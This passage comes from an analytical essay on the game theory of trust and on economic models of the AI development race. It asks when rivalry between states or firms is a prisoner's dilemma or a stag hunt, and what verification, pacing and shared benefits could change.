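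Taking turns would help them. If Anna moves first and Boris sees her move, she can no longer get 3 by defecting, because even a normal Boris would defect in reply and leave her with 2. If she cooperates, she gets 4 from a normal Boris and nothing from a bad one. She now needs to be only 50 per cent sure that Boris is normal, and she is 60 per cent sure. But if Boris mistakes cooperation for defection a quarter of the time, and retaliates when he does, the trust she needs goes back up to two thirds.

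### Reassurance

Boris could also try to prove that he is normal. Kydd (2007) argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* that even states that strongly mistrust each other can prove they are trustworthy, provided they really are. In Kydd's model, neither side knows whether the other is benign, with the preferences of a stag hunt, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma. They meet twice, so each can learn about the other from the first meeting.

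In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) illustrate the model with these payoffs. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from defecting alone, 0 from mutual defection and −1 from cooperating alone. A hostile player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from defecting alone, and its other payoffs are the same. In a single meeting, a benign player would cooperate only if it thought the other player was at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. Suppose that the chance of meeting a benign player is only one in three, and that both players treat cooperation in the first meeting as proof of being benign and defection as proof of being hostile. The table gives each type's expected total over both meetings if it cooperates or defects in the first.

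| Stakes of first meeting (second = 1) | Benign, cooperates | Benign, defects | Hostile, cooperates | Hostile, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When the stakes are 0.4, both benign and hostile players do better by cooperating, so a friendly gesture doesn't reveal a player's type. When the stakes are 3, both types do better by defecting, so nobody makes the gesture. When the stakes are 1, benign players cooperate and hostile ones defect, so each player learns the other's type. Mikhail Gorbachev's steps to disengage from Europe in the late 1980s similarly persuaded suspicious Americans because an expansionist leader would have had too much to lose by taking them.

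Offensive realists, who think that states have to assume the worst about each other, doubt that such a middle range exists in practice. A gesture small enough for a frightened state to risk may also be small enough for a deceiver to copy. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) argues that reassurance works if trustworthy players will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. In the model they will, because both types lose the same amount if the other side exploits them, but only the hostile type also gives up something by not exploiting the other side.

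Kydd concludes that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". This is correct in the model, but the margin for error becomes very small as mistrust grows. The first meeting works as a signal if its stakes are between about 0.67 and 2 when the chance of a benign partner is one in three, but only between 0.2 and 0.25 when the chance is one in ten.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums. As the model predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second meeting when the stakes of the first had been in the middle range. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of all cooperative moves in the first meeting when its stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. But where the chance of a benign partner was one in three, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to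 cooperate in the second meeting, even after mid-range stakes in the first. The players knew the exact odds of having a benign partner and saw each other's moves without error, which governments and companies rarely do.

Kydd thinks that conflicts between two benign rivals who fight by mistake are probably a small share of all conflicts. He does not count the Cold War as one of them, because he thinks Soviet leaders gave good grounds for most of the suspicion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky dispute the general claim. In their model of repeated meetings, two normal players eventually settle into peace if both can see when one has misread the other. But if a player cannot tell that the other has misread its move, conflict can remain quite likely even when such errors are very rare. Rivals may therefore benefit from sharing what their monitoring shows, as well as from monitoring each other.

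### Trust in repeated dilemmas

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so beliefs matter in the dilemma too if the players expect to meet again. Skyrms takes a dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one. The players choose between constant defection and the grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects. On average over the whole game, two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 2.5 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4.5 and the cooperator 1.5. The trust threshold is therefore two thirds, meaning that a player does better by cooperating only if the probability that the other will cooperate is above that level.

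With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the same two strategies, the trust a player needs depends on the discount factor as follows.

| Discount factor | Trust needed to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | No amount is enough |
| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

When the discount factor is below 0.5, temptation is enough to make players defect. Just above 0.5, even players who are fairly optimistic about each other may defect out of distrust, while at 0.9 only a deeply suspicious player would. The main obstacle to cooperation between two rivals can therefore change from distrust to temptation if they start to think the contest will end soon.

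*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) uses the same threshold to explain why some experiments produce much more cooperation than others. It pools data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. By the seventh repeated game, 14 per cent of players cooperated in the first round when the payoffs and discount factor made sustained cooperation impossible for self-interested players. When sustained cooperation was possible, 49 per cent did, so about half the players still defected in the first round even though cooperation could have been an equilibrium.

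### A test for real rivals

Jervis writes that inspection can ease the security dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. This suggests testing whether an actor would hold back if a rival promised to do the same and the actor could verify the promise but remained free to do as it liked. If the actor would hold back under those conditions, distrust was the obstacle, and otherwise it was temptation.

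This is different from asking whether the actor would accept an agreement that bound both sides. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would sign one, since mutual cooperation brings 3 and mutual defection only 1, so the Staffordshire potters' petition does not show which of the two games they were in.

| Game | If the rival verifiably holds back | If offered an enforceable deal binding both |
|---|---|---|
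| Stag hunt | Holds back | Accepts |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects | Accepts |
| Deadlock | Defects | Refuses |

The terms of the promise also matter. An actor who would exploit a rival that is certain to hold back unconditionally may still cooperate with one that will hold back only as long as the actor does. The conditional promise is the more realistic one to ask about when rivals meet repeatedly.

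An actor's motive is harder to identify if it keeps racing after a rival's verified promise to stop than if it stops too. An actor that keeps racing may be giving in to temptation, or it may expect the rival to change its mind. As Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors, and even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will not become aggressive later. The actor may also be worried about a third competitor that has promised nothing.

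*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 critique, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. However, the test does not require a complete model, only knowledge of what the actor prefers to do once the rival has held back.

An actor's statements about what it would do are weak evidence of its motive. Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to understate what it could gain by exploiting the other side, and a state that plans to exploit the other has the same reason to do so. An AI company that says it would pause if its rivals did may be sincere, but it could easily say this without meaning it. The company's response when a rival actually delays a model would be more informative, as would its willingness to pay for a way to check whether rivals have paused.

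## One-shot models of the AI race and when they give a prisoner's dilemma

In October 2026, the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI held a meeting mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. One view at the meeting was that starting this process is a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reports that some attendees thought this was the wrong game.

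The simplest models of the AI race can support either view. In them, two players each choose once without seeing the other's choice. A few assumptions about what the players can win and lose determine which game they are playing.

### The RAND model

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The model leaves out companies because it assumes governments direct them. Exactly one country will develop AGI and get A, while the other gets a smaller amount, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons and war.

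The four payoffs are therefore

R = 0.5A + 0.5B

T = (1 − x)A + xB − c

P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

and the two reasons to defect are

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The expression (0.5 − x)(A − B) is the value of speed, or the extra chance of coming first multiplied by what coming first is worth. It is always positive, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. If the value of speed is larger than c, the country also accelerates when its rival holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, the game has the payoffs of a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

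Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The value of speed is 0.2 × 80, or 16.

| Shared cost | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 25 | 51 | 60 | 35 | 19 | Stag hunt |

In the second case, a country will hold back only if it is more than 64 per cent confident that its rival will too. In this model, the trust threshold is the value of speed divided by c, here 16/25. It falls to 50 per cent when c is 32 and to 10 per cent when c is 160, so countries need less trust to avoid a more dangerous race.

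However, c does not appear in P − S. A country that is sure its rival will accelerate expects to suffer c whatever it does, so no danger is large enough to make it hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of when to deploy AGI, finds that the size of the shared catastrophe has no deterrent effect at all. In the RAND model, this is true only when the rival accelerates.

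Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. They do not say whether this condition holds, and nobody has measured A, B, x or c. The numbers above are only illustrative, and changing one of them by 15 points was enough to produce a different game.

### Five ways to change the payoffs

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) helps to show which changes matter. Written while all three were at OpenAI, it lists five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each factor corresponds to one quantity in the game.

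| Factor | Meaning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company is more confident that the other will cooperate | q rises |
| Shared upside | Cooperating together is worth more | R rises |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | S rises |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone gains less | T falls |
| Shared downside | Defecting together is worse | P falls |

Elster defined a collective action problem as one in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each person does better by not cooperating given what they expect the others to do, so their definition covers the stag hunt as well as the prisoner's dilemma. They note that the stag hunt is easier to solve, since any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. The reverse is not true, because trust alone can solve a stag hunt but not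 a prisoner's dilemma.

In the RAND model, greater danger lowers T, P and S by the same amount, so it reduces the temptation to race but doesn't change the fear of being left behind.

### If holding back means building nothing

In the RAND model, two countries that hold back still get AGI, but more safely. Many people who call for a pause mean that nobody should build AGI for now. In a model of that kind of pause, both sides get 0 if neither builds. If one side builds AGI first and does so safely, it gains W and its rival loses L. Whoever builds it has a probability p of losing control, which brings doom, and each side then loses D. If both build, each is equally likely to be first.

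A side whose rival has paused can expect (1 − p)W − pD from building alone. It does better to pause as well if that is less than 0, which means that

pD > (1 − p)W, or p > W / (W + D).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1 per cent, and if it is equally bad, 50 per cent. A mutual pause is stable above the crossover, but below it each side would break the pause even if it was certain that the other would keep it. The next table uses W = 10, L = 10 and D = 90.

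| Chance of doom | T | R | P | S | Trust needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | No amount is enough |
| 11% | −1 | 0 | −9.9 | −18.8 | 90% |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | 44% |
| 50% | −40 | 0 | −45 | −50 | 11% |

The crossover does not depend on L, the harm from losing that people who favour racing often stress, because a rival that has paused cannot win. L does affect how much trust a side needs. If L rises from 10 to 30, a side that puts the chance of doom at 20 per cent needs to be 62 per cent confident that its rival will pause, instead of 44 per cent. Fear that the rival will win is therefore a reason to insist on good verification, but it does not by itself make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

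The result depends heavily on the ratio of D to W, and leaders may disagree about that ratio even if they agree about p. A leader who hopes that AGI will cure ageing within their lifetime might value winning almost as much as they fear doom, which would put their crossover near 50 per cent.

### The case for racing and two replies

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. This case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or probably will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. That year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the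 first atomic bombs.

Advocates add that faster development would bring medical and economic benefits sooner. It might also help safety research, which needs advanced systems to study and to use as research assistants. If AI begins to improve itself, a small lead could quickly become a large one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this case as a prisoner's dilemma, then change one payoff at a time.

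| Argument | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race makes catastrophe more likely | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first change concerns catastrophes such as nuclear war and loss of control. They also reply to the point about safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. And discovering that a system is dangerous is of little use if competition prevents its developer from stopping. But the first change lowers only P, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

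Next they reduce T, because a country might need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, and it could lose its lead if those rivals stole its models or sabotaged its data centres. With T equal to R, a player who is sure the other will hold back has nothing to gain or lose by racing. Only the last change, raising R from 3 to 5, produces a stag hunt.

That change is the hardest to justify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation would reduce the risks further, through measures such as joint safety research, verification and enforcement. But the two sides would need verification and enforcement to trust each other in the first place. Counting the benefits of these two measures in R assumes that the players have already solved part of the problem.

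They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to do so. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Holding back may well have this effect, but only if the rival can see the choice and respond to it, which a one-shot game with simultaneous moves rules out.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the advocates' main assumptions and argue that these lead to the opposite conclusion. They consider superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all thinking tasks. If it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that could defeat a superpower would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use the system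 against their own democracy. States should therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning, which would make the race a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt.

Their payoffs are T = 2, R = 10, P = 1 and S = 0 when the column player's number is read first in each cell. In the usual order, the game would be harmony. A state with the first set of payoffs needs to be only 11 per cent confident that its rival will cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile, which fits their claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

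Another example in the same paper implies a much higher threshold. Suppose the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent, and the chance that China will build one if it does not at 20 per cent. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build. It would hold back only if it was more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one. The thresholds differ mostly because being left behind is much worse in this example than in the table, where holding back alone is only one point worse than a mutual race. If S in the table fell to −10, the trust needed would rise from 11 to 58 per cent.

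Katzke and Futerman also assume that states seek security rather than supremacy. Advocates of racing usually describe their motives this way, so the assumption is fair in a reply to them, but it removes much of the temptation to defect. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government that wanted superiority for its own sake could have a T larger than R, and so could a company racing for revenue.

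### When one side is ahead

The models so far treat the players as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead has a leader and a laggard. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses gives up that speed, but if it still wins, the outcome is safe. Winning safely is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale.

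If losing the race safely is worth nothing and the more capable side is quite likely to win (W = 1 and σ = 0.1 in their notation), their formulas give the values in the next table. Each state pauses if it thinks C is above the number shown.

| Leader's chance of winning at equal pace | Leader, if laggard pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader pauses | Laggard, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
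| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 88% | Always pauses | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If both states put C at 2, the type of game depends on the size of the lead. Equal states are in a stag hunt. When the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning, it would still pause if the laggard did, but the laggard would race anyway, so both race. When the leader's chance is 88 per cent, it pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

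Verification could produce a mutual pause only between the equal states. With a 73 per cent leader, the laggard is tempted to race even if the leader pauses, but sharing the benefits could reduce that temptation. If the loser of a safe race got 0.3 instead of nothing, the laggard would pause alongside the leader whenever it put C above about 1.7, and the game would again be a stag hunt.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable pause are becoming more likely to be met, because experts, voters and governments see loss of control as a greater danger than they used to. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters and the international AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government puts C above the relevant threshold. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary from the same research group (Chair Ethics and AI at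 KU Leuven), says that whether the conditions are currently met is "a separate question".

### Whether one racer is as dangerous as two

In the RAND model, the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that could change the game, and it matters a great deal.

The stag hunt with c = 25 becomes a harmony game if each country that accelerates adds a cost of 25. When both accelerate, the cost is then 50, so P falls from 35 to 10, while S stays at 19. Holding back is therefore best even against a rival that accelerates.

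Now suppose that the loss is 25 when both accelerate and half that when only one does. T rises to 63.5 and S to 31.5, while R and P stay at 60 and 35, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Both examples add the racers' risks together, but the first starts from the danger posed by one racer and the second from the danger posed by two.

It therefore matters how dangerous a single developer would be with no rival close behind. Many people who warn about the AI race say that competition causes much of the danger because it leaves less time for safety work. This argument is meant to discourage racing, but it can also imply that a country whose rival had paused would have more reason to go ahead, because a lone developer would be safer.

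### When one side thinks the risk is low

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries agree about the risk. Suppose instead that one side puts the chance of doom at 20 per cent and the other at 5 per cent, in the model where holding back means building nothing, with W = 10, L = 10 and D = 90. The worried side then has the payoffs of a stag hunt, and the confident side has those of a prisoner's dilemma. The confident side therefore builds whatever the other does, and the worried side builds too if it knows this.

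Askell and colleagues had already pointed out that if less cautious companies underestimate the risks, cautious companies have less reason to expect cooperation and more to fear from being overtaken. Better verification would not help, since it would only confirm that the less cautious companies were still building.

The confident side might still accept an enforceable agreement, because it expects −4.5 from a mutual race and 0 from a mutual pause. This depends on L, which measures how much it would mind losing. If L is 2 instead of 10, a side that puts the chance of doom below about 4 per cent prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause. For that side the game is a deadlock, and it would refuse even an enforceable agreement.

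The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar boundary. Without the risk of catastrophe, two players who always choose unsafe development would each expect 68 points in total, compared with 59 for two who always choose safety. Joint unsafe development is therefore worse than joint safety only if its maximum risk of losing everything is above about 13 per cent. Below that figure, neither player has a reason to negotiate mutual safety unless they come to see the danger as greater.

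## Models with many firms, repeated choices and hidden progress

In a real AI race, several companies compete, each can change its pace from month to month, and each sees only part of what the others are building. Models in which two players choose once leave out all of these features. Economists have been adding them, mostly in 2026, and this affects whether the companies in a model race out of temptation or distrust.

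### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of a race with many teams. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Cutting safety therefore makes a team more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely if that team wins.

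If skill varies at random between 0 and 1, and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, the model gives these average chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Everybody knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, skill counts twice as much | 0% | 42% |

When teams know nothing about skill, even their own, safety benefits a team only if it wins, and a team with many rivals probably won't. Each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 when there are two teams and 1/5 when there are five. When skill is public, the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up, who could otherwise overtake it by taking fewer precautions. Teams that know they are almost equally skilled give up almost all safety.

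This result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager model a race in which luck also affects who wins. Rivals who learn that they are far apart can then spend more on safety, while those who learn that they are close spend less. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public usually reduces the danger, except when a small lead is very likely to bring victory. Both models cover what rivals know about each other's capabilities, but not what happens when a company can check whether its rival is keeping a promise.

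The terms of the race also affect how many teams enter. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) treat the race as a contest in which every entrant pays for research but only the winner gets the prize. Weaker teams stay out, so Naudé and Dimitri expect the number of competitors to remain small.

### Too many firms for any of them to gain

Even a small number of firms may be too many. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety slows the firm down but makes its AGI less likely to bring doom. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

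Beyond a critical number of firms, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet every firm keeps racing. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

A company in this position can sincerely say that the race is a bad bet for everyone, including itself. But it might still carry on, though more slowly, if all its rivals withdrew, because achieving AGI becomes worthwhile again when there are fewer firms than the critical number. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may want rules for the whole industry because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This is plausible, but wanting such rules, like the Staffordshire potters' petition, fits a prisoner's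 dilemma as well as a stag hunt.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but that their effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with two or three developers and reduce it in a more crowded one.

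### When waiting means that the rival deploys

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* starts later, when two states are deciding whether to deploy AGI. Suppose that deploying reduces a state's payoff by 8 and that the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first state to deploy gets the whole value of AGI and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, a catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by 100.

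The expected cost of the catastrophe is 20 for each state, whichever deploys, so it doesn't affect whether coming first is better than coming second. Coming first is better if AGI is worth more than 10, since 80 per cent of 10 covers the cost of 8. But the first state can expect an overall gain only if AGI is worth more than 35. If AGI is worth between 10 and 35, each state would deploy at an expected loss rather than let the other deploy. The paper calls this range the "suicide region". If the catastrophe costs 1,000, the top of the range rises to 260, while the bottom stays at 10.

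A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry, and that reason grows with the damage a catastrophe would do. If it puts its own chance of building a safe system at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70, deploying first reduces its expected damage by 10. That is more than the cost of 8, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing.

One remedy in the paper is to share AGI's value with the state that comes second. In the example with a catastrophe of 100, the suicide region disappears if that state gets about 42 per cent of the value.

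In this model, if one side waits, its rival always deploys. The model omits the possibility that neither deploys, as did the British army's railway memorandum of 1903. It is therefore a good description of a state that is certain its rival will not stop, but it cannot be used to determine whether the rival would stop.

### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow for mutual restraint. Two firms can change speed at any time, and each sees the other's changes. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. It represents progress in research on controlling AI or in institutions' preparations. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits may happen at any moment. Firms that start level with the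 threshold can race, or they can "pace" by slowing down enough to stay level with it.

Suppose that progress at top speed raises a firm's own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent. The threshold rises at half the top speed, and both firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. The hazard, or yearly rate of disaster, is constant above the threshold. The table below shows the results of the model's formulas, with payoffs in years of current profit. The last column shows how long firms could hide their progress from each other before pacing broke down.

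| Hazard above threshold | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium if progress is visible | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.0 | 4.3 | Racing | None |
| 6% | 4.0 | 3.8 | Racing or pacing | 0.9 years |
| 9% | 4.0 | 3.4 | Racing or pacing | 6.1 years |
| 12% | 4.0 | 3.1 | Pacing | Any |

At 3 per cent the firms are in a deadlock and would refuse even an enforceable agreement to pace. The public might still want one, because the firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits.

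At 6 and 9 per cent the game is close to a stag hunt. Racing is the best reply to a firm that always races, but both firms prefer mutual pacing and can sustain it. At 12 per cent a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has the same three zones if each player must either always play safe or never do so. In that version, unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is below 51.5 per cent, and safe play is the only equilibrium when it is above 92.1 per cent.

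In the example, no level of hazard produces a prisoner's dilemma as long as the firms can see each other's progress. A firm that breaks away from the threshold cannot exploit a slower rival for long, because the rival speeds up as soon as it sees this. Pacing can therefore last whenever both firms prefer it to racing, for example if they follow a version of the grim strategy.

Hidden progress can make cheating profitable again. AI companies use new models internally before they release them. If a firm's rival learns about a model only when it is deployed, the firm can race in secret and build a lead that the rival never makes up. At a hazard of 6 per cent, mutual pacing breaks down when the delay before release is longer than about ten and a half months. Both firms would still earn more by pacing together than by racing together, but each would gain by cheating, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

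Verification can therefore remove the reward for cheating as well as reassure a distrustful company. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, could work inside the companies and report on progress before deployment.

Pacing also becomes harder the longer firms put it off. If they are already above the threshold, they have to pause while safety catches up, losing growth and remaining in danger. They would accept a wait of up to about four and a half months at a hazard of 6 per cent, and up to 15 months at 9 per cent, but would rather race on if it would take longer.

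### When one firm may never stop

Distrust matters more in an earlier model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In this model, a firm that stops developing its technology cannot start again. Only further development creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and it learns that the rival has stopped only after a random delay.

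In the main example, racing for one unit of time carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster. The following thresholds assume that this unit is a year and that news takes two years on average to arrive. If each firm thinks its rival is less than about 9 per cent likely to be willing to stop, every equilibrium is an endless race. Between 9 and 17 per cent, firms may either stop together at once or race for ever. Above 17 per cent, a firm can gain by stopping first if its rival would otherwise race on. The thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous that even a small chance of ending it is valuable.

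Faster news does not always help. The results below are for the case where each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

| Average delay before news arrives | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Both stop together, or both race for ever |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | Both race for ever |
| Less than 7 months | One firm can gain by stopping first, and a willing rival follows once it gets the news |

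When news that a rival has stopped travels slowly, a firm that waits for proof spends years in danger. Moderately fast news makes the wait short enough to be tempting, but if both firms wait for the other to stop, neither does. When news is very fast, the two still do not stop together, because each would rather the other stopped first. But a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon, which makes the risk worth taking. A partial improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where trust is low, unless the two sides agree on a date to stop together and have a reason to keep to it.

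The example also assumes that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the technology remained dangerous after both firms stopped, a higher level of risk could prolong the race, because firms that expect to be ruined anyway have little to lose. Risk that rises as they continue would restrain them.

### The contest for the prize and the shared danger

A firm can have two incentives to go faster than is good for the industry. It may win business from its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure each incentive. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

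In one model, three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each uses another 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Slower progress gives safety research more time before the most dangerous systems arrive. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The labs compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating any one rival by 2.5.

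Most of the important inputs are assumptions. Two are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, and that it has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share.

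| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for all three labs, at the level that is best for them jointly. This nearly halts capability research. Progress continues mainly because the labs' computing power in the model doubles every six months whatever they do. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by only 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

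Moving from a race to the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The contest's share of this reduction depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction. If each lab is first made to count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent.

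The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard enough to make up for what the lab loses by waiting. Because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, every private benefit of speed weighs three times as much as it would if the lab counted all of it. The contest therefore raises the required reduction in hazard by 0.075, compared with 0.025 if labs counted all of the danger.

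The large share that Gan attributes to the contest results partly from how the model was set up. If the chance of catastrophe were 75 per cent, impatience and the danger that labs leave out of their decisions could not fully explain why labs would use half of their computing power for research, so the model attributes the rest to the contest. At 25 per cent, there is less left to explain, and the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, no contest of any strength fits the assumed research share, because labs would exceed it even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of only 5 to 10 per cent, although a forecast for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general one.

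These labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would speed up even if it knew the other two would keep to the common rule, so a voluntary promise would not hold. One lab acting alone achieves little. If it cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two still compete with each other and ignore most of the danger they create, so they slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about 27 per cent of what the same cut would achieve if it bound all three.

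Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, under which companies promised safety audits but no limits on speed. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, moving faster would become less dangerous. The labs would respond by increasing capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, using all their remaining computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. Gan does not model what auditors might discover or prevent, so the estimate covers only the effect of devoting more computing power to safety, and the accord could achieve more or less.

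### Where the models disagree

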